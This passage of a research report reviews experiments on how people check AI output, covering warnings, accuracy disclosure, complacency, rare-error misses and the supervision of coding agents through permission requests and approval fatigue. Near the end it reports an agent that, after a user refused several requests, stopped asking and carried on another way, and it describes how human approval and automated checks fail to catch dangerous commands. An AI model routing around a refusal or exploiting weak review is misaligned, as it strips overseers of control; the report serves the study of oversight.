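| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

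Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error is better than emphasising accuracy. The order of the first three rows fits this, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant. Only the "20% wrong" and no-information groups clearly differed, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. Vicente and Matute also cite experiments by Kim and Song, who compared the same two statements and found no difference. Telling people an error rate may help, but there is little evidence that the wording matters.

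The general warning appeared to have a large effect in the second experiment but had almost none in the third while the AI was on. The two experiments used the same warning and nearly the same procedure, so the fairest estimate of its effect is probably between the two results. Averaged across both experiments, people who read the warning made errors on 24% of these pictures, while people who didn't read it made errors on 32%.

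People who never had the AI got 4% of these pictures wrong (last row). In the third experiment, the AI therefore raised the error rate by about 31 percentage points, and the warning reduced that increase by three points.

People who read no warning still knew roughly how often the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, they estimated that 22% of its recommendations had been wrong, when the true figure was 17%. But they still followed many of the wrong recommendations, which they couldn't identify from the error rate alone.

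Some of the errors also continued after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning then made four times as many errors on these pictures as people who had never had it. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning protected people at this stage, because those who read it no longer differed significantly from the group without AI. However, they didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group either.

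In the second experiment, people who read the warning rejected 83% of the AI's wrong recommendations and 1.5% of its right ones. People who didn't read it rejected about 70% and 1.2%. A rough signal detection analysis gives a sensitivity (d′) of 3.1 with the warning and 2.8 without it, and a response criterion (c) of 0.6 with it and 0.9 without it. People who read the warning seem to have been both better at spotting errors and readier to reject recommendations, but false alarms were so rare that a few answers could change these figures. In the third experiment, d′ was 2.7 with the warning and 2.8 without it.

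A warning that doesn't mention a particular picture can improve d′ if it makes people look carefully, because anyone who did so could see which colour was more common. Most office work is harder than judging these pictures. In a study by Kupfer and colleagues, people who were warned that a personnel dashboard made errors opened more of the applicants' details but didn't choose significantly better applicants.

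### An instruction to be sceptical

An employer can go further and tell people how to behave. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this on 131 people in four small experiments. In two, people sorted geometric shapes by a rule they had to work out, and in the other two they judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. Everyone did the task first without help and then, at least a day later, with advice from a pretend AI.

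All participants read that the AI was generally very good but made some errors. Half also read that these errors could be obvious to humans and that human intuition was useful for spotting them. This half was told to use the advice but remain cautious, and to decide for themselves when to rely on it. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, but its accuracy fell in steps to 45% before returning to 90%.

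The sceptical instruction did not help overall. Advice raised people's d′ for sorting the pictures by an average of 0.85 with the instruction and 0.89 without it. The difference is small enough to be chance, and Peters and Scharlau describe it as no change with a slight tendency to get worse. One of the four experiments favoured the instruction, but the other three showed no benefit or a slight loss.

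This d′ measures how well people told one kind of picture from another. A more useful measure for oversight is how well they told good advice from bad, which can be calculated from how often they followed each.

| | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice (hits) | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Rejected right advice (false alarms) | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| d′ | 1.19 | 1.17 |
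| c | 0.45 | 0.49 |

*The d′ and c values treat everyone's decisions as one pool.*

People told to be sceptical rejected very slightly more of everything and were no better at choosing what to reject. Their ratings of trust and distrust were similar to the other group's, so the instruction didn't clearly make them more distrustful. The experiment is therefore better evidence about one way of asking for scepticism than about whether scepticism is useful.

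Both groups noticed when the advice got worse. Their trust fell and stayed lower after the advice recovered, but they then used the advice as successfully as before. Trust ratings again did not track behaviour.

Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers on chatbots, which people see once or learn to ignore. They mention an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2024) in which a disclaimer did reduce over-reliance, perhaps because it stayed on the screen throughout. If so, the budget manager might benefit more from a reminder beside the salary total than from a page of advice she read in January.

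### Disclosing how good the AI is

General warnings leave people to guess how bad an AI is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) told people the AI's exact score. Their 545 participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and could keep their own guess or switch.

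The researchers selected the AI's guesses so that one, two or three of the five were right. Half the participants learned this score before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess: not told | Told | Change in own accuracy: not told | Told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

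Without the score, people switched about equally often whether the AI was poor or good, and they expected it to be right about 60% of the time. Showing the score therefore changed little when the AI was about that accurate, and made people more cautious when it was less accurate. This fits the idea that people's expectations about errors set their criterion. A label gives people only a rough idea of how many errors to expect, so it is less informative than a published score.

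Bhattacharya and colleagues report that disclosing the AI's score prevented the drop in accuracy caused by the worst AI. But the two groups ended up almost equally accurate, at 26% without the score and 25% with it. The uninformed group had more accuracy to lose because its initial guesses happened to be better. The evidence that people relied less on a bad AI once they knew its score is much stronger than the evidence that this made them more accurate.

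The score applied to all five transcripts together and did not show which guesses were wrong, so any benefit had to come mainly from relying on the AI less overall. An employer also has to know the score before disclosing it. These researchers knew exactly how many of the five guesses were right, but an AI vendor's accuracy figure for budgets in general may not hold for one department's ledger.

### Effort, pay and attitudes

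Reviewers may also let errors through because objecting takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables and marked one figure in each as correct or incorrect. Half the workers also had to find and type the correct figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

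People who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures. They missed more of the AI's errors, which the researchers present as a warning about mental shortcuts, but they also "corrected" fewer figures that were already right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Four of the seven scored tables contained errors, so for accuracy to rise by two points while people caught fewer errors, the rate of false corrections must have fallen by about five percentage points or more. The difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics.

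The extra work thus mostly raised the threshold for objecting. Some people probably avoided flagging errors to save themselves the trouble. Others may have looked for the correct figure and found that the AI was right. In a budget, a higher threshold would be harmful, because a missed salary does far more damage than a needless query. The same problem could arise wherever approving takes one click and objecting takes a paragraph, as may be true of some approval prompts for coding agents. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person flag errors and another correct them, which removes the incentive to stay quiet but requires a second person.

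A small bonus didn't make workers more careful. Half of them could win £0.75 for finishing in the top 10%, which was worth an average of 7.5 pence each on top of a £1.95 fee. The experiment didn't test a larger bonus. Early mistakes by the AI didn't make workers more careful either. It got the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and workers checked the next seven about equally well in both cases.

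How people felt about AI did predict their performance. About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey on this a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The workers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that an instruction to be sceptical achieves nothing, because the two studies measured different things. Beck and colleagues compared people by how sceptical they already were, and the more sceptical ones may also have been more careful or known more about where AI fails. Participants in Peters and Scharlau's study showed a similar pattern when compared by attitude instead of by instruction. Those who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice, but also gained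 less from right advice.

The sceptics in the greenhouse gas task also raised more false alarms, so part of their advantage may come from flagging figures more readily. That habit suited a task in which most of the scored figures were wrong. In a budget with one wrong line in ten, it could produce more needless queries than extra catches, so this study may not justify choosing sceptics as reviewers.

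Other errors survived because people didn't know enough to recognise them. A warning or a better button can encourage people to check, but it can't give them that knowledge. Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions.

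### Procedures compared with role labels

The table lists these effects alongside some effects of labels. In rows with two figures, the first is without the change and the second is with it.

| Change | Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI employee" instead of "AI tool", all managers | Wiles and colleagues | Errors caught | 41%, 41% |
| The same, managers at firms with AI on a chart | Wiles and colleagues | Errors caught | 37%, 30% |
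| "AutonoDrive" instead of "DriveAssist", with matching training | Singer and Jenness | Took over five seconds to retake the wheel | 6%, 23% |
| Label giving a work partner higher status | Hinds and colleagues | Correlation with relying on the partner | −0.04 |
| Devil's advocate instead of recommender, 65% model | Ma and colleagues | Mistakes when the model was wrong | Fewer (p < 0.05) |
| Judging before seeing the AI | Agudo and colleagues | Right when confirming or modifying a wrong rating | 34%, 43% (could be chance) |
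| "20% wrong" instead of no information | Vicente and Matute | Errors on pictures the AI got wrong | 29%, 13% |
| General warning, experiment 2 | Vicente and Matute | Errors on pictures the AI got wrong | 30%, 17% |
| General warning, experiment 3 | Vicente and Matute | Errors on pictures the AI got wrong | 35%, 32% (could be chance) |
| Sceptical instruction | Peters and Scharlau | Wrong advice accepted | 46%, 44% (could be chance) |
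| Disclosing that the AI is 20% accurate | Bhattacharya and colleagues | Switched to the AI's guess | 22%, 14% |
| Having to type a correction | Beck and colleagues | Overall accuracy | 66%, 68% |

Several procedures had larger effects on what they measured than the "AI employee" label had on the average manager. The table can't show whether procedures matter more than names, however, because the measures differ. An eight-point fall in switching to an AI's guess can't be counted as half the benefit of a 16-point fall in errors, because switching less is only useful when the AI is wrong. Slow reactions while driving can't be converted into missed budget lines either.

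The tasks also differed in how much careful checking could help. People could diagnose the tissue pictures almost perfectly without help, so a warning only had to make them look. They did barely better than chance on the game show transcripts on their own, so more care would not have helped much. The managers were professionals reviewing familiar kinds of document under time pressure, while most of the other participants were students or online workers. A warning that worked on students might do nothing for a finance director who has already seen many like it.

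A procedure's effect can vary between similar experiments. The same general warning cut errors by about 13 points in one experiment and by three in the next, with the same pictures and almost the same instructions. The "AI employee" label at chart firms had a seven-point effect, so the warning looks stronger than the label in the first experiment and weaker in the second.

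## What happens to checking as the assistant becomes more accurate

A manager who has approved good AI drafts for a year will probably read the next one less closely, whatever her employer calls the system. This may be careless or a sensible use of her time, depending on how often the system is wrong, how serious its errors are and how good she is at finding them.

### When a check pays for itself

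Checking an item is worthwhile when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong budget line costs the department $500, the manager catches 80% of the wrong lines she checks, and each check costs $10 of her time. The break-even error rate is 10 / (0.8 × 500) = 0.025, or 2.5%. A $10 check saves $40 on average if one line in ten is wrong, but only $4 if one in a hundred is wrong, so at that rate checking isn't worth her time.

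On these invented figures, she is complacent if she skips lines that are wrong more than 2.5% of the time. That break-even rate depends on the stakes and on her skill. If a wrong salary line costs $5,000, the rate for salaries falls to 0.25%, so with a 1% error rate she should still check the salaries but can skip the stationery. If she caught only 30% of the wrong lines, the break-even rate would rise to 6.7%, because checking is less useful for people who miss more errors.

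The formula leaves out the harm a reviewer can do by flagging correct lines. In the earlier budget example, the manager flagged four of the 180 correct lines. If each of those flags cost $100, the break-even rate would rise from 2.5% to about 3%. As the system becomes more accurate, a larger share of her flags will be on correct lines.

She also has to know the error rate, which she can only learn by checking some of the lines. So a random sample can be worth checking even when checking every line isn't. Without a sample, she couldn't tell if a software update had raised the error rate from 1% to 5%.

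#### More work, more errors

People tend to give a better system more to do. The figures below are again only an illustration.

| | Earlier system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 1% |
| Errors made | 100 | 100 |
| Share caught | 80% | 30% |
| Errors that slip through | 20 | 70 |
| Errors that slip through, per 1,000 outputs | 20 | 7 |

Each output is now less likely to pass on an error, but three and a half times as many errors reach people in total. A firm that tracks only the error rate per output will see an improvement and miss this increase.

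It may still be reasonable to let the 70 errors through. If each missed error costs the firm $500 and each check costs $10, carefully checking all 10,000 outputs would cost $100,000 and prevent only $40,000 in losses. If each missed error costs $5,000, the same checking would prevent $400,000 in losses, and catching only 30% of the errors would be a serious failure by the reviewer.

#### When the reviewer bears little of the loss

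A reviewer may lose less from an error than the firm does. If a wrong line costs the department $500 but the manager would pay only $100 to avoid the embarrassment, her own break-even rate is 12.5%. When the error rate is between 2.5% and 12.5%, her employer wants the line checked, but she has no selfish reason to check it. The budget with one wrong line in ten falls in that range.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a fuller model on this gap. A worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and how much effort to spend checking the AI's answer. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. The worker has no biases and picks whatever suits them best.

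Because of this, a small improvement in the AI can cause a sudden change in behaviour. In the paper's main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65% right. A right answer instead of a wrong one is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the firm. If a worker can hardly spot AI errors and a task by hand takes them 1 unit of effort, they will work by hand, because doing so raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, which is worth 1.4 units to them.

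If the AI improves to 70%, working by hand gains the worker only 0.7 units, less than the effort it takes, so they hand over every task and check nothing. The accuracy of the finished work then drops from 75% to 70%, even though the AI has become more accurate. Counting the worker's saved effort at the example's rate of 0.3, the firm is 1 unit worse off per task. Once the AI passes 75%, the work is more accurate than what the worker managed alone. The damage therefore occurs in a middle range, where the AI is accurate enough that workers stop checking it but still less accurate than a worker alone.

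This result is theoretical, and real people rarely switch so abruptly. When Huang and colleagues add a rising cost of heavy delegation, the jump becomes gradual. They also find that firms that can observe checking can shrink the harmful range by rewarding it directly.

### Attention when little goes wrong

The cost formula assumes that the manager can check as well as she likes whenever she chooses. Psychologists have long doubted this. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators who monitor chemical plants and aircraft. She cited vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also monitor a system poorly once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing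 what they are.

Checking a budget is less tedious than watching a steady dial, since every line is different and the manager can take a break. The remark about logs applies better to a budget, because the manager's initial beside a line shows very little except that she reached it.

People check the assistant even less carefully when they have other work to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concludes that complacency arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Most offices have these competing tasks, because employers usually bring in an AI so that staff can do something else.

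How much the system does also matters, apart from how often it is right. In cockpits and control rooms, more automation tends to improve results when it works and worsen them when it fails, especially once the automation chooses actions instead of only supplying information. A budget system that drafts the figures is more automated in this sense than one that only retrieves last year's.

#### Rare errors are easier to miss

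The closest laboratory evidence on rare errors comes from visual search, where people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and say whether it is there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers show the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%.

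In these experiments, people mainly raise their criterion, c, when targets become rare, and their sensitivity, d′, hardly changes.

A sensible reviewer would do some of this deliberately. Take the manager's sensitivity of 1.76 from the earlier example, and again let a missed error cost nine times as much as a needless query. When 10% of the lines are wrong, the best criterion is zero and she catches 81% of the errors. When 1% are wrong, the odds against an error in any line are 99 to 1, and the best criterion is

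c = ln(99 / 9) / 1.76 = 1.36

With that criterion she catches about 31% of the errors, down from 81%, which is close to the fall in the table of 10,000 outputs. Yet she sees just as well, tries just as hard and makes the best possible use of what she sees. A low catch rate on a very accurate system is therefore weak evidence of complacency unless somebody has worked out how harmful the missed errors are. The right target would still be 81% only if missing an error were 99 times as bad as making a query.

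People don't seem to adjust fully to the stakes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports experiments in which paying unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, but when reward and rarity had opposing effects, rarity had the stronger one. If reviewers behave the same way, they will check too little on the lines where errors are rare but would be disastrous.

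It is less clear that the effect carries over to documents. Caruso and colleagues describe several tasks, including spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells, in which people became more cautious about reporting a target when targets were rare, but only if they got feedback on their answers. Feedback probably matters because it teaches people how rare the targets are. A manager seldom hears whether a line she approved was wrong, so the effect may not apply to her. But a vendor who tells her that the system is 99% accurate also teaches her that errors are rare.

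*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn", and most attempts to reduce it have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven, which included slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that improved detection mixed in bursts of trials with many targets and gave feedback during them, but it also increased false alarms. An employer could copy the bursts by planting errors in some batches of documents, but Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors would avoid that objection if reviewers knew that a person had put them there.

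### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Visual search experiments vary how common the targets are, usually without any AI. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, varied an AI's accuracy directly, with professionals doing a familiar job. He hired 181 recruiters to pick candidates who were good at mathematics, paying them their normal hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 CVs built from the records of people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew each candidate's real score.

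He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The first 12 CVs were practice with feedback. The table covers the other 32 CVs and includes only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per CV | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
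| Right decision to interview or not | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

*Averages calculated from the paper's regressions.*

Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop making an effort. The evidence for a difference in effort is solid, but the difference arose because recruiters with the 75% accurate AI slowed down. They spent about ten seconds longer on each CV than recruiters with no AI, while recruiters with the 85% accurate AI took about as long as those with no AI. The 75% group opened about as many sections of each CV as everyone else, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking.

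The accuracy result is much weaker. On the plain decision, the two groups differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06) only on the ten-point scale, where people also score higher for being confident when they are right.

The 53% figure is also odd. If an AI and a recruiter are each right about 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they must agree on at least half of them, and their agreement can be as low as 53% only if they almost never make the same mistake. If "following" the AI means agreeing with it, these recruiters rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations and 31% of its right ones. That would be surprising for people who scored 72% on their own, so the word may mean something else here.

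#### What the recruiters read about the AI

*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), a blog post about the experiment, draws a different main lesson. The better AI would have scored 85% alone, while recruiters who used it scored 74%, so if accuracy was all that mattered, the firm should have let the AI decide.

Collins also noticed that the groups differed in both the AI's accuracy and the words used to describe its performance. One group read that its AI had performed "very well", made "a few mistakes" and was right in about 85% of cases, while the other read that its AI had performed "well", made "some mistakes" and was right in about 75%. Nobody can tell which of these differences mattered, but Collins suspects the wording had more effect than the numbers.

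Recruiters could hardly have learned the difference between 75% and 85% accuracy, because they tried their AI on only eight practice CVs and got no feedback afterwards. On eight CVs, an AI that is 75% accurate makes two mistakes on average, and one that is 85% accurate makes slightly more than one. Most of what recruiters believed about the AI must therefore have come from its description, so the experiment tests the effect of how an employer introduces an AI at least as much as the effect of its accuracy. Accuracy figures can matter too, as they did in the game show experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, but an accuracy of 20% is much more alarming than one of 75%.

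Dell'Acqua's mathematical model helps explain why a better AI might hurt in some jobs and not in others. A person in the model follows the AI unless its chance of being wrong exceeds the effort of working out the answer. This is the cost formula with a perfect catch rate. People are always right when the AI is useless, because they work everything out themselves, and when it is perfect, because they always follow it. Accuracy is lower in between because people sometimes follow the AI when it is wrong.

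That result holds only if people find the right answer whenever they try. His recruiters got about 72% right unaided and were unlikely to exceed 85% however carefully they worked. A firm in that position gains little from keeping its staff alert, unless they have information the AI doesn't.

### When the reviewer knows less than the system

More and more reviewers are in that position, including some of the best qualified. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics. Each had a numerical answer that nobody could guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to write and run code, solved 49 of them for an average of less than $3 each.

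The researchers had at first marked Astra wrong on several more problems. They took these back to the experts who had supplied them, and the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

So the AI exposed errors in the experts' answer key, which was supposed to measure the AI's own accuracy. This should happen more often as systems improve. Suppose an AI gets 2% of problems wrong, an expert gets 8% wrong, and they never make the same mistake. They will disagree on about one problem in ten, and the AI will be right in roughly four out of five of those cases. An expert who overruled it every time would lower its accuracy from 98% to 92%, much as the recruiters lowered theirs from 85% to 74%.

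The comparison was still useful because each disagreement made somebody check again. It worked well here partly because agreement was also strong evidence, since two parties are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by accident. When a manager and an AI both think a memo "sounds right", their agreement is not strong evidence that it is.

Independent solutions are also expensive. Suppose reworking a problem takes a day of an expert's time, which costs $1,000, the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and the expert would catch 80% of its errors. Reworking the problem then pays only if a wrong answer would cost more than $62,500. Few people could do this work, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

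#### Checks that don't require solving the problem

Four decades ago, Bainbridge asked how a human is supposed to decide which of a computer's decisions to accept if the firm installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." At best, she thought, operators could judge whether the computer's decisions were broadly acceptable.

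*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view of today's systems. Its model of a firm assumes that people can verify an AI's work only within their own expertise, because to anyone else its errors look like correct answers. In the model, a firm that automates junior work should hire fewer but more knowledgeable juniors, because their job becomes catching errors and avoiding sending too many cases to senior staff.

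The assumption is reasonable for many errors, but too strong as a general rule. On one of the physics problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related research paper instead of using the data given in the question. Experts would call that error subtle, but a patient reader who couldn't solve the problem might have caught it by comparing the numbers in the question with those in the working. Weaker models made cruder mistakes. Two of them applied formulas for five dimensions to a problem set in four.

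A reviewer who is less able than the AI can still check its work in several ways. The budget manager can confirm that the draft uses this year's ledger and that the department totals add up. She can have a second system do the same job and look into any differences, though two systems that learned from similar material may make the same mistakes. She also knows things that aren't in the ledger, such as the two hires she approved who start in March. An AI that forecasts far better than she does will still get the salaries wrong if nobody has told it about them.

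Mathematics is the clearest case. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, among those that AI agents have solved, and OpenAI released a formal proof with the solution. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so nobody needs to be as good at mathematics as the system that wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask.

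Few jobs allow that, and partial checks can mislead. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems for AI, warns that in theoretical physics a matching number does not show that the argument behind it is valid. Similarly, a budget's total can be right only because two errors cancel out.

Bainbridge suggested that the computer make its decisions by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. That still seems useful, and for the budget it might mean a draft that links every figure to its source and gives a reason for every growth rate. The manager would be more likely to catch an error and each check would take less effort, so more checks would be worthwhile.

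### Does the label matter once people know the record?

If an AI's name affects checking by changing how many errors people expect, the effect should weaken as they get evidence of how many errors the AI actually makes. How quickly it weakens depends on how well people learn from the AI's record.

People rely more on an AI that makes fewer errors, but perhaps they adjust too little. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI that got one, three or five of ten diagrams wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, each worth $0.50 if the AI succeeded. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

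If the AI's record was a fair guide, the chance to use it was worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Bids fell by only six cents as this value fell by 20. Participants wrote their own instructions for the AI, so they may have had good reason to expect a different success rate. But people who see a system fail half the time and bid only slightly less for it have probably not taken full account of its record, so other things, such as the system's name, could also influence them.

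Whether the AI had failed on the easy diagrams or the hard ones also made no significant difference to participants' bids. They didn't bid like a budget manager who distrusts a system's forecasts because it can't copy a travel figure. The experiment measured willingness to use an AI and gave participants no work to check.

A rough calculation shows that a record of errors could remove most of the difference between the two labels for someone who learned from it properly. Suppose "AI tool" leads the manager to expect errors in 10% of lines and "AI employee" leads her to expect 1%, and she gives either expectation as much weight as 20 lines of experience. If she then checks 200 lines and finds ten errors, her estimate becomes 5.5% for the tool and 4.6% for the employee. The gap shrinks from nine percentage points to less than one, and both estimates are above the 2.5% at which checking is worthwhile.

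She only gets there if she checks the 200 lines. If she expects a 1% error rate, a check isn't worth $10 to her, so under the "employee" label she may never start. A label could therefore matter most in a new system's first few weeks. An employer could largely prevent this effect by having somebody check a sample and publish the result.

Publishing the error rate would help less if managers check an "AI employee" less because they think checking is somebody else's job. A more accurate estimate of its errors won't change their minds about who is responsible.

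## How people supervise AI agents in daily work

The budget manager gets one draft and can read every line if she has time. An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it produces anything, so the person in charge has to choose which steps to look at. Software development has the best record of how people choose, because coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex log what they did and when the user stepped in.

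The sources on this daily work don't show whether a role label changes how people supervise AI. Some researchers write about "agents" and others about "assistants", but none gave people the same system under two names and compared how they supervised it.

### What the supervisor sees

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair the page where customers reset their passwords. The agent may first propose a plan, such as changing two files and adding a test. If the developer agrees, the agent reads and edits files and runs commands, and its actions scroll past on the screen. It stops to ask for permission before some of them. The developer then gets the finished change, with added and deleted lines marked, and decides whether to put it into the product.

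Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each user instruction led to about ten actions by the agent on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users who seemed expert in the subject got about 12 actions from each instruction, compared with five for novices. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. This suggests that most people set the plan and leave the agent to work out the steps, though the figures are approximate because a language model judged who made each decision and how expert each user was from the transcripts.

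Permission requests let people approve or reject an agent's individual steps, but often give them little information for deciding. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in current products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code that script contains. In the 290 incident reports the same paper examines, it finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do, with a few reports falling into both groups.

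Refusing an agent's request may not prevent the refused action either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals.

### Approval fatigue

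Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. It describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By August 2026 the share had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands automatically.

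A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a developer who read every request and refused only the dangerous ones would still approve 99.9%.

Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people refuse the requests they should. Partway through each coding session, the request on the screen showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

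The exact figures may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Each session also contained only one dangerous command, and even alert people miss rare targets more often. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even so, 13.6% is so low that only a very large correction would make having people approve each command look like a reliable safeguard.

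Anthropic was arguing for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the check let through. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, so human review of this kind would have added less than one percentage point. In August 2026 Anthropic made the check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users on those plans now see far fewer requests, and the 97% figure describes an arrangement that is becoming less common.

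Other companies' products have the same problem. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, warns that relying on users' approval creates a high risk of fatigue. Often the only alternative is an automated reviewer that users can barely control. Another option is a sandbox, which confines the agent to an area where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's figure that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%.

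*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that people write in advance with approving each action and with automated review. As Salerno and colleagues summarise it, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and the rules stopped less overreach than either alternative. Deciding once about each kind of action, when they weren't busy, might have spared participants the fatigue, but they had set most of their rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. When the requests came, they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

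### Whether experienced users have stopped looking

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (single stretches of work), compared with 5% for new users.

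Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. In its view, new users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". A more worrying interpretation is that they have mostly stopped watching the agent and interrupt only when a problem is too obvious to miss.

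We can't tell from the interruption rate which of these readings is right. Someone who approves each step can object by refusing a request, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once they turn the requests off, they have to interrupt the agent to object, so the rate can rise even if they aren't paying more attention. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic points out.

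Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they inform or correct the agent this way in about 3% of turns.

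An average can also hide large differences between people. If one experienced user in five interrupted 25% of turns and the other four interrupted 5%, the same share as beginners, the average would still be 9%. Most experienced users would be approving less and interrupting no more than before.

Salerno and colleagues asked developers how they oversee agents. The table shows the responses of the 107 who answered these questions. They could choose more than one answer.

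| Way of overseeing an agent | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupting, redirecting or stopping it | 69% |
| Checking the result at the end | 52% |
| Setting limits in advance | 51% |
| Letting it run with little active monitoring | 40% |
| Reviewing changes step by step | 31% |

A third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 70% said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky. So a developer may check every line of a payment system but ignore what an agent does to a weekend project. Deadlines can also make people less careful. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing a job due in three hours.

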